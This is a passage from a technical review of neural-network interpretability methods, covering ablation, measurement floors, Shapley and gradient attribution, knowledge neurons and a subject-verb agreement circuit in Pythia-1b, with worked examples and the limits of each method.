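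In all the main settings, the effect of zeroing both groups together was within 0.09 nats of the sum of their separate effects. Most of the cancellation can therefore be explained by simple addition, without backups or repair. Ranking neurons by the absolute size of their effect would put writers and cancellers together at the top, and someone who ablated the whole list might then conclude that none of them matters.

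### Single neurons below the measurement floor

An effect can also go undetected because it is too small to measure. Mishra examined this in a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, meaning that it learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Mishra ablated feed-forward neurons individually and in groups, and measured the change in the model's loss on the reasoning it writes before answering mathematics problems.

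The median change for single neurons was 0.000024. Mishra determined the smallest detectable change with a sham perturbation, a disturbance about the size of a rounding error that should have no real effect. This gave a measurement floor of 0.0001, about four times the median change for single neurons.

Mishra also checked that the scores were reproducible by splitting the data in half, scoring the units separately on each half and correlating the two rankings. The correlation was 0.06 for single neurons, −0.37 for groups of three, 0.37 for groups of 30, 0.78 for groups of 100 and above 0.8 for larger groups. By both checks, the smallest measurable unit was about 100 neurons.

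Mishra then compared the effect of ablating each of 50 groups of 100 neurons with the sum of the effects of ablating its neurons individually. The sum was negative for all 50 groups, which predicts a fall in loss, but ablating the neurons together increased the loss in 45 groups. The joint effect was typically about a tenth the size of the sum. Mishra concludes that the neurons' effects cancel out.

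This result requires either strong interactions between the neurons or an error shared by the individual measurements. Cancellation between members is not enough, because it would already have reduced the sum of the individual effects. A small shared error would be enough. If each measurement were too low by 0.000022, about a fifth of the floor, the error would add up to −0.0022 over 100 neurons. With a true joint effect of 0.0002 and no interactions, the measured sum would be −0.0020, matching both the opposite sign and the ratio of one to ten. The experiment can't rule this out because the individual effects are below the floor. Mishra's gradient-based estimates for single neurons also failed a validation test, with a correlation of 0.65 with true ablation effects.

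The floor depends on the measurement as well as the model. Mishra ran the models in 16-bit arithmetic, and higher precision might make smaller effects detectable. Even with the median effect below the floor, a few neurons could have effects far above it, and the correlation over the whole ranking could be low even if the same few neurons always came first. The results show that a complete ranking of single neurons was meaningless in this experiment, but some individual neurons may still matter in the model.

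Attention heads are much larger units than neurons, and their effects can be large enough to measure. In a preliminary test, removing one head reduced the smaller distilled model's accuracy from 60.4 to 2.6 per cent. Mishra draws no conclusion from this because the test had only three random comparisons per model, and removing one random head from the larger distilled model also lowered accuracy by 45 points.

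### Which tokens to score

An importance score also depends on which part of the text the experimenter measures. Mishra scored every head twice, by how much ablating it increased the loss on the final answer and by how much it increased the loss on the reasoning. The models usually state the answer in their reasoning, so they only have to copy it at the end. Their average loss on the answer tokens was between 0.00009 and 0.0036 (probabilities of about 99.99 and 99.6 per cent), which left almost no loss to attribute.

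Mishra then used both scores for pruning. In each model, Mishra pruned the number of heads that halved accuracy when heads were ranked on the reasoning tokens. The table shows how much accuracy was lost when the same number of heads was pruned by their ranking on the answer tokens instead.

| Model | Share of answer-token importance on one head | Heads pruned | Accuracy lost (points) | 95% interval | Runs |
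|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled, 1.5B | 96.9% | 40 of 336 | 27.6 | 18.8 to 37.3 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 26.0% | 44 of 336 | 32.2 | 26.4 to 38.6 | 5 |
| Distilled, 7B | 99.6% | 118 of 784 | −1.1 | −18.6 to 21.2 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 59.8% | 118 of 784 | 20.5 | −7.4 to 38.4 | 3 |

The loss is clear in both 1.5-billion-parameter models but unresolved in the 7-billion-parameter models. In the distilled 7-billion-parameter model, the three runs gave −7.2, 22.8 and −18.8 points, which vary too much for their near-zero average to show that the choice of tokens makes no difference.

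Saturation may not be the main reason for the loss. Mishra also scored heads on the final answer after deleting the reasoning from the text, which makes the answer hard to predict, so the target isn't saturated. In the two smaller models, results were 27.6 and 35.9 points lower than when heads were scored on the reasoning, a loss at least as large as with the saturated target. Answer-based scores apparently miss heads the model needs to write the reasoning, whether or not the answer is easy to predict.

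Mishra preregistered the prediction that models with more of the importance on one head would lose more accuracy. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.80, the opposite of the predicted direction. But there were only four models, and random orderings of four would give a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, a third of the time. Mishra reports the question as unresolved.

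### Six heads in a classifier and a few neurons per layer

Two studies give opposite impressions of how much a few top-ranked units matter. In one, Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) scored the attention heads of a DeBERTa classifier that detects prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a text to manipulate a language model. Their score multiplies how far a head pushes towards one class by how much it contributes to the residual stream. Removing the six top-ranked heads lowered F1, which penalises both missed attacks and false alarms, by at most 0.014. Removing heads chosen by one of the simpler rankings they tested for comparison lowered it by 0.015.

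The classifier missed 257 more attacks out of about 10,000, but correctly passed 50 more harmless prompts. Removing the heads that ranked highest for harmless prompts made it miss 138 more attacks and wrongly flag only nine more harmless prompts, so this selection was hardly specific to its intended class. Bouger and colleagues conclude that their score identifies heads with a causal role. They suggest redundancy as an explanation for the small effect, but did not test it. There was no comparison with random heads, so the score may also have missed the heads that matter. Cancellation is another possibility, since some heads push towards each class. Self-repair seems less likely, because most of the dominant heads are in the last two layers and little of the network comes after them to compensate.

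In *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied neurons involved in emotional language in Llama-3.2-3B. For each of six emotions, they found a direction in the residual stream that distinguishes it from the others. They ranked neurons by how strongly they push the stream along this direction, zeroed the top neurons in every layer, and measured how much the stream's projection onto the direction fell. Zeroing the top two to four neurons per layer caused most of the drop, and zeroing up to 128 per layer added little. Zeroing random neurons had a negligible effect, averaged over ten draws.

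"Two to four per layer" amounts to 56 to 112 neurons over the model's 28 layers. The test also resembles the selection, because it measures movement along the direction that Wang and colleagues used to choose the neurons. They summed the results over all layers, so what a neuron writes in an early layer can be counted again in every later layer where it persists. Because they didn't test whether the ablated model still wrote emotional text, the ablation shows only that these neurons are necessary for much of the internal signal, not that the behaviour depends on them.

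The three studies measured different things, so their results don't conflict. Even a small effect changes the movement along a direction, while F1 changes only when a prompt crosses the boundary between the classes. Mishra averages the loss over all the reasoning tokens, many of which may not depend on a given neuron. Wang and colleagues also selected the neurons with the largest contributions, while Mishra reports the median for single neurons. Different behaviours may also rely on different numbers of units, but these studies can't show whether they do because they also differ in model and measure.

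Even two measures of the same output can give opposite results. *Through the Looking Glass* compared the drop in the correct token's logit with the drop in its lead over an alternative token's logit. In up to 45 per cent of cases in GPT-2, one measure showed that a removal helped and the other that it harmed. The lead is the safer measure, because a token's logit can fall without making the token less likely if the other logits fall equally.

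### Choosing the size of unit

Anyone with the data can check split-half agreement as Mishra did, preferably averaging the correlation over several random divisions. Each half has less data than the full sample, so the result understates how reproducible the final scores are. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) uses the Spearman–Brown formula to correct for this:

$$\rho = \frac{2r}{1+r},$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the halves. Mishra's 0.78 for groups of 100 neurons becomes about 0.88. For a claim about the top units, it is also worth checking how many of them appear at the top in both halves.

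As with Wanda's ranking of rows, high agreement doesn't show that a score is right. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found sets of connections in Gemma-3-12B that were stable across halves but scored near zero on a test of how well they reproduced the model's behaviour.

A sham perturbation is a run of the full ablation procedure with a change that should make no difference, such as adding a rounding-sized error to an activation. Repeating it many times shows how much the measured output varies. An average ablation effect within that range can't be distinguished from numerical noise. Writing the original activation back unchanged may not alter the output at all, which would understate the noise.

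Researchers can choose a unit size by running both checks on several sizes, such as single neurons, groups of 10 and 100, and whole heads. The smallest size that passes both is a sensible starting point. Mishra's threshold of 100 comes from one model family and one measure, so it isn't a general rule. More data or higher numerical precision may lower the threshold.

A group can pass the checks and still be poorly chosen. A random group may combine neurons that write a signal with neurons that cancel it, or include a main unit but not its backup. Grouping neurons by the sign of their effect or by a shared function reduces this problem when that information is reliable. Larger groups also disturb the network more, which makes layer-matched controls more important.

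## From a list of important neurons to an account of the mechanism

If removing a set of neurons damages one behaviour but removing layer-matched random sets doesn't, and this result holds for several replacement values, then the network needs those neurons for that behaviour. We still don't know what each neuron computes, which inputs it uses, how the neurons' outputs combine, or what would happen under an untried intervention.

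More ablation can't always show what each neuron detects. A network might recognise zebras when neurons A and B are both intact, but fail if either is missing. In one version of this network, A detects stripes and B detects hooves, and in another the roles are swapped. Both versions give the same results for all four combinations of intact and ablated neurons, so every score calculated from those results is the same too, including the Shapley score. To tell the versions apart, one has to find out what makes each neuron respond, for example by showing the network a striped curtain.

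### A processor with each transistor removed

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested the methods of neuroscience on a system whose mechanism engineers already know. They simulated the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers with 3,510 transistors. They disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether the processor could still start three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Each of the other 385 mattered to only one or two of the games.

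Some transistors were necessary for only one game, so one might call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording describe this finding as "grossly misleading", because transistors carry out simple functions, such as parts of an addition, that aren't specific to any game. They don't expect the pattern to carry over to other games. The lesion results are correct for these three games, but it is a mistake to infer a transistor's role from them.

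Engineers can say what a good account of the processor looks like. The processor reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and switches on the parts that carry it out, such as the unit that adds two stored numbers. That unit consists of one-bit adders, the adders consist of logic gates, and the gates consist of transistors. At each level, an engineer knows how the outputs depend on the inputs. The lesion results contain none of this information, and don't even distinguish a transistor in the clock from one in an adder if all three games need both.

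*Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* cites this study as evidence against lesioning elements one at a time. Shapley scores would measure each transistor's contribution to starting Donkey Kong more fairly, but would still not reveal that some transistors add numbers. The paper says that the Shapley value by default "does not reveal mechanisms", and treats it as a guide to where to look.

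In the Space Invaders network, recordings of activity were needed to explain why losing neuron 0's inhibitory loop is so harmful. They also showed a competition between actions. When the input driving neuron 0 ("no action") rises, the input driving neuron 4, which represents an action the intact network often chooses, tends to fall.

A processor differs from a trained network in many ways, and starting a game involves many functions at once. Jonas and Kording think lesions would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation. This is a reason to study neural network behaviours that isolate one computation, such as making a verb agree with its subject, before trying to explain performance on a broad benchmark.

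### The same output by a different route

Another way to look for the neurons behind an output is to prune the network for one image, keeping the smallest set of neurons that still gives the same output. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, 2021) showed that the remaining neurons may not be the ones the intact network used.

A network with four ReLU neurons shows how this happens. On some image, the first-layer neurons $a$ and $b$ both have an activation of 1. The second layer computes $c = \max(a - b, 0)$ and $d = \max(b, 0)$, and the output is $c + d$. In the intact network, $c$ is 0 and $d$ is 1, so the output comes entirely through $b$ and $d$. If we prune $b$, then $d$ falls to 0, but $c$ rises to 1 because $b$ no longer inhibits it, and the output is still 1. A search for two neurons that preserve the output can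 therefore return $a$ and $c$, although removing either of them from the intact network does not change the output.

Khakzar and colleagues designed an algorithm to find such pathways. It repeatedly removes the neuron with the lowest score, but spares "dead" neurons, whose activation is zero, because they may become active once others are gone. They ran it on VGG-16, an image classifier, with 1,000 photographs, and kept 10 per cent of the neurons. About 69 per cent of these had been dead in the intact network. An existing pruning method that was not designed to find such pathways also kept some dead neurons, about 8 per cent in its best configuration.

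Khakzar and colleagues recommend selecting neurons by their contribution to the output instead, using either activation times gradient or integrated gradients. Both scores are zero for a dead neuron, so these selections are guaranteed to exclude dead neurons, and their doing so isn't evidence in their favour. Better evidence comes from images that Khakzar and colleagues generated to maximise the output using only the selected neurons. For a photograph of figs, with 98 per cent of the neurons excluded, the generated image still contained figs when the neurons were selected by contribution, but looked like noise for most of the pruned pathways.

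The study thus supports using attribution scores and counts against using preservation of the output as a criterion. It suggests that high-scoring neurons represent the relevant parts of the image, but it doesn't explain how the network gets from those parts to the answer "fig".

A dead neuron's score also depends on the replacement value. Its Shapley score is zero if removing it means setting its activation to zero, because the activation is already zero, but replacing that activation with the neuron's average can have a large effect. A neuron's inactivity can carry information, as in the grammatical circuit described below, where certain neurons respond to plural nouns and are almost inactive for singular ones.

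### Activity and contribution

A neuron's activity may not reveal its role. Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, tested this on a 36-unit recurrent network they had trained to continue a chaotic series of numbers. They calculated a Shapley score for each unit at each time step, which gave every unit a curve, and the curves added up to the network's output. Unit 32's activity was almost flat, staying between −0.0003 and 0.007, but its contribution to the output was large.

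Part of the reason is scale. The output is a weighted sum of the units' activities, so a large weight turns a small change in a unit's activity into a large change in its contribution. The unit with the largest weight had a narrow range of activity and a wide range of contributions. Anyone who knows the weights can correct for this. But the curves also differed in shape, which rescaling cannot explain. Some units' contributions rose with their activity, some fell, and some had no correlation with it.

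Non-linear functions cause such differences because they make a unit's contribution depend on the values of the other units. Suppose the output is $\tanh(x_1 + x_2)$, a function that levels off at 1 and −1, and $x_1$ is 1. If $x_2$ is also 1, the Shapley contribution of $x_1$ is 0.48. If $x_2$ is −1, the contribution of $x_1$ is 0.76, though $x_1$ hasn't changed.

The recurrent network also shows the limits of completeness. We can divide its output by giving each unit its activity times its weight, which is what it adds directly, or its Shapley contribution, which is the average effect of having it in the network at all, including its influence on the other units. Fakhar and colleagues point out that both sets of curves add up to the same output. We therefore can't tell from a correct sum which division describes what a unit does.

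### Naming a filter from its top images

Ghorbani and Zou also examined what their critical filters respond to. For each of four categories, they took two of the most critical filters and displayed the five training photographs that activated each one most strongly. They then used Deep Dream to generate an image for each filter, adjusting the pixels until the filter responded strongly. This is how they identified the zebra filter for diagonal stripes. One of the dumbbell filters seemed to respond to dumbbell shapes, and the other to people with visible arms, probably because photographs of dumbbells often show someone holding one.

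Five photographs are a tiny, extreme sample of a training set of more than a million. The filter may help the network recognise most zebras at much lower activations, where it may respond to something else. Photographs also contain many things that occur together, such as stripes, legs and grass, so it is hard to tell which of them the filter responds to. The generated image is better evidence of this because the procedure changes the picture and so finds something that causes the filter to activate, though it finds only one way of doing so.

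Even a correct label describes only what activates the filter, not how later layers use its output. The arms filter might raise the score for dumbbells or lower the scores of categories that rarely appear with people, and its top images would be the same in either case. The ablation results don't show which it does, because Ghorbani and Zou report the drop in recall for groups of filters and not for each labelled filter alone.

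The microprocessor is also an example of how labels can mislead. Jonas and Kording found five transistors whose activity varied strongly with the brightness of the pixel most recently sent to the screen, although none of them is directly related to brightness. The pattern probably arose because the processor does different things at different stages of the game.

Some neurons, called polysemantic, respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes one in an earlier relative of Inception-v3 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The images that activate a neuron most can hide this. Suppose a filter has an activation of 10 on striped animals, which appear in one photograph in a thousand, and 6 on wire fences, which appear in one in a hundred. All five top images will show striped animals, though fences account for six sevenths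 of the filter's total activation. Someone who labels it a "stripe filter" may not realise that ablating it also removes whatever it does for fences.

A filter's label is easier to trust if someone has tested it on new images. Researchers can write a description based on photographs sampled from the filter's whole range of activations, then check how well it predicts the filter's response to other photographs. They can also test how the network uses the filter by editing the stripes out of a zebra photograph, manually restoring the filter's original activation, and checking whether the network recognises the zebra again.

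### Formal limits

The main formal results about attribution concern input features, such as pixels or a loan applicant's income. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) argues that the Shapley axioms don't by themselves make the scores good explanations. One problem is choosing a value to replace a removed feature. If the features are correlated, the replacement may produce an applicant who couldn't exist, and avoiding this requires assumptions about how the features cause one another.

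This problem is less serious for neurons. An experimenter can fix a neuron's output and let the later layers recompute theirs, so the causal relations come from the network itself. The result still depends on the value chosen to replace the neuron's output.

In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove more generally that, for sufficiently rich classes of models, attribution methods that satisfy completeness and linearity can do no better than random guessing when used to infer how a model behaves. These methods include integrated gradients and Shapley-based scores.

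A single neuron shows the idea. Let its activation be 1 and its baseline 0, and compare two ways in which the output might depend on the activation $u$:

$$f(u) = u, \qquad g(u) = 3u - 2u^2.$$

Both functions equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual activation, so by completeness the neuron's score is 1 in both cases. But raising the activation from 1 to 1.1 raises $f$ to 1.1 and lowers $g$ to 0.88. The score correctly gives the effect of resetting the neuron to its baseline, but it doesn't show whether a small increase in activation would raise or lower the output.

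The same reasoning applies to any hidden layer, since one can treat its activations as the inputs to the rest of the network. But the theorems establish only that failures are possible, not how often they occur in trained networks, where scores may do much better than guessing. They also don't rule out using a score to predict the intervention it estimates. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. For neurons, that means carrying out the intervention, such as the small increase in this example.

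### Knowledge neurons

The same gap between an effect and an explanation is central to a dispute about facts in language models. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2022) used integrated gradients to find feed-forward neurons in BERT that contribute to completing factual sentences. Suppressing these neurons made the correct word less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely. Dai and colleagues called them knowledge neurons and proposed using them to update or erase facts.

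Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested a related assumption, that the best place to change a fact is where it seems to be stored. They located facts by denoising, the method described above that restores activations in a corrupted run. Knowing which layers this identified barely helped predict which layer to edit, and editing a different layer could replace the fact just as well. The study compared layers and didn't test the neurons that Dai and colleagues had found, so it is stronger evidence against inferring where a fact is stored from a successful edit than against the effects of those neurons.

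Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) objected to the term "knowledge neuron" in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* They showed that the same editing methods also change how a model handles certain points of grammar. They concluded that feed-forward weights store complex patterns, but that these patterns don't amount to knowledge.

The ablation results are compatible with either description. If a neuron raises the probability of "Paris" whenever the preceding words mention France and a capital, suppressing it will damage the answer, whether we describe it as storing a fact or linking words. The two descriptions lead to different predictions about edits. If an edit changes the fact, the model should also give different answers to reworded questions and to questions that depend on the fact, such as which city contains the French parliament. If it changes only a link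 between words, the effect should mostly be limited to the original wording.

### Turning a ranking into a circuit

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) started from a ranking and came much closer to a mechanism. They studied how Pythia-1b, a one-billion-parameter language model, makes English verbs agree with their subjects. The model has to continue "The key to the cabinet" with "is" and "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". Any mechanism must detect whether the subject is singular or plural, carry that information to the position just before the verb, and favour the matching verb.

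They measured behaviour by the agreement gap, which is the log-probability of the correct verb minus that of the wrong one. The gap averages 3.48 in the intact model, so the correct verb is typically about 32 times as likely. They then measured the necessity and sufficiency of each candidate component. Necessity is the share of the gap that disappears when the component's activation is replaced with its average. Sufficiency is how far the gap moves towards the opposite sentence's gap when the component's activation is replaced with its activation on that sentence.

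They first looked for the component that carries the information. Of the model's 128 attention heads, head 7 in layer 13 (counting from zero) reached 67 per cent on both measures, and the next best head reached 14 per cent. A single direction in head 7's 256-dimensional output accounted for nearly all of the effect. Fixing only that direction at its average removed 71 per cent of the gap, while fixing the other 255 dimensions slightly increased it.

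Next they ranked the feed-forward neurons by relevance patching, a version of activation times gradient that treats the network as locally linear to get a less noisy gradient. It takes about 40 seconds for each position in the sentence. They added a few neurons by hand from a separate search for neurons that write along the direction that represents number in the residual stream, which gave 21 candidates. They then left out each candidate in turn, dropped the one that mattered least, and repeated this until three were gone. The remaining 18 neurons and the head form the circuit.

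The neurons' roles were worked out from their inputs and outputs. Ten of the neurons act at the subject, in layers 1 to 12. Across 447 pairs of nouns, their average activations were between 1.0 and 3.6 for plurals and close to zero for singulars. Activations were also close to zero for 144 verbs, adjectives and other non-nouns. These neurons therefore detect plurals, and their inactivity marks a singular subject. The other eight act just before the verb, in layers 14 and 15. Three favour the correct verb, and five oppose it. Ablating those five together widened the gap by about 25 per cent.

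Ablating the whole circuit reduced the gap from 3.48 to 0.76, a necessity of 78 per cent, and its sufficiency was 83 per cent. When Yao and colleagues tested the head together with all the neurons in the same layers and positions, more than 6,000 times as many neurons, necessity and sufficiency were only slightly higher, at 83 and 88 per cent. They also ran a much stricter control than a few random sets, leaving the circuit alone and giving all the other neurons in those layers and positions activations from unrelated sentences. The gap hardly changed, even when those sentences had subjects of the opposite number.

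They then tried the circuit on sentences unlike those they had used to find it.

| Sentences | Sufficiency of the circuit |
|---|---|
| Original type ("The guard near the doctors") | 83% |
| New subjects | 82% |
| New verbs | 85% |
| Relative clause after the subject | 80–89% |
| Nothing between subject and verb | 78% |
| 80 sentences adapted from Wikipedia | 82% |
| Adverb before the verb ("The guard near the doctors often") | 42% |

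When the verb follows an adverb, exchanging the circuit's activations no longer reverses the model's preference, and on average the model still prefers the original verb. Yao and colleagues suggest that the eight neurons near the verb may work only directly after a noun. A list of scores would not have shown where to look next. Because the account assigns a job to each part, researchers could keep the subject neurons and the head and search for other neurons that do the last step after an adverb.

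### How much of the work the scores did

The study also supports the usual reply to the arguments above, that a score doesn't need to be an explanation as long as it shows researchers where to look. Pythia-1b has 131,072 feed-forward neurons, each of which can act at several positions. Relevance patching and integrated gradients each ranked all 18 neurons in the circuit among the top 35. Yao and colleagues use the ranking to form hypotheses, which they then test with interventions.

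The agreement is partly expected, because relevance patching supplied many of the candidates and both methods use gradients. At least 17 of the top 35 neurons are not in the circuit. Some of these may act at the preposition, which was deliberately left out of the circuit, but nobody could have worked out from the ranking alone which neurons to keep or what any of them do.

The ranking also became less reliable further down. Yao and colleagues compared two ways of computing it: direct-effect scoring, which leaves out a neuron's effects through later feed-forward blocks, and total-effect scoring, which includes them. If neuron A acts only by activating neuron B in a later block, A scores zero under direct-effect scoring, but both neurons get credit under total-effect scoring. The two lists shared 42 of their top 50 neurons but only 356 of their top 1,024. A researcher who studies the first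 few dozen neurons would therefore reach similar conclusions with either method, but one who claims that a thousand particular neurons are responsible would name mostly different neurons depending on the method.

A model can also use different mechanisms to produce almost the same behaviour, so a description of its mechanism at one point in training can be wrong at another. Pythia-1b was already 99 per cent accurate on the task after 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps. At that point, it took about 555 of the top-ranked subject neurons to reach 50 per cent on both necessity and sufficiency, and a head in layer 15 carried most of the information. By the end of training, accuracy was 95 per cent, about 31 neurons were enough, and the head in layer 13 carried most of the information instead.

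Yao and colleagues don't claim their circuit is complete. A second head and some neurons at the preposition also carry information about number. The important head reads from the preposition about half as strongly as from the subject, and the circuit doesn't explain how the information reached the preposition. The circuit also leaves out the feed-forward block in layer 0, because ablating that block at the subject damages predictions in general. They suspect that the model first determines whether the noun is plural in this block. If so, the circuit explains only what happens after that step.

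The description of the ten subject neurons as plural detectors also needs further testing. Every plural subject in the templates and the Wikipedia sentences ends in "s", as do most of the plurals in the noun list, so some of the neurons might respond to the spelling rather than the grammatical number. Sentences with irregular plurals, such as "The children near the doctor", would help distinguish the two. If the neurons detect plurals, they should be active for "children", and replacing their activations with those for "child" should push the model towards "is".
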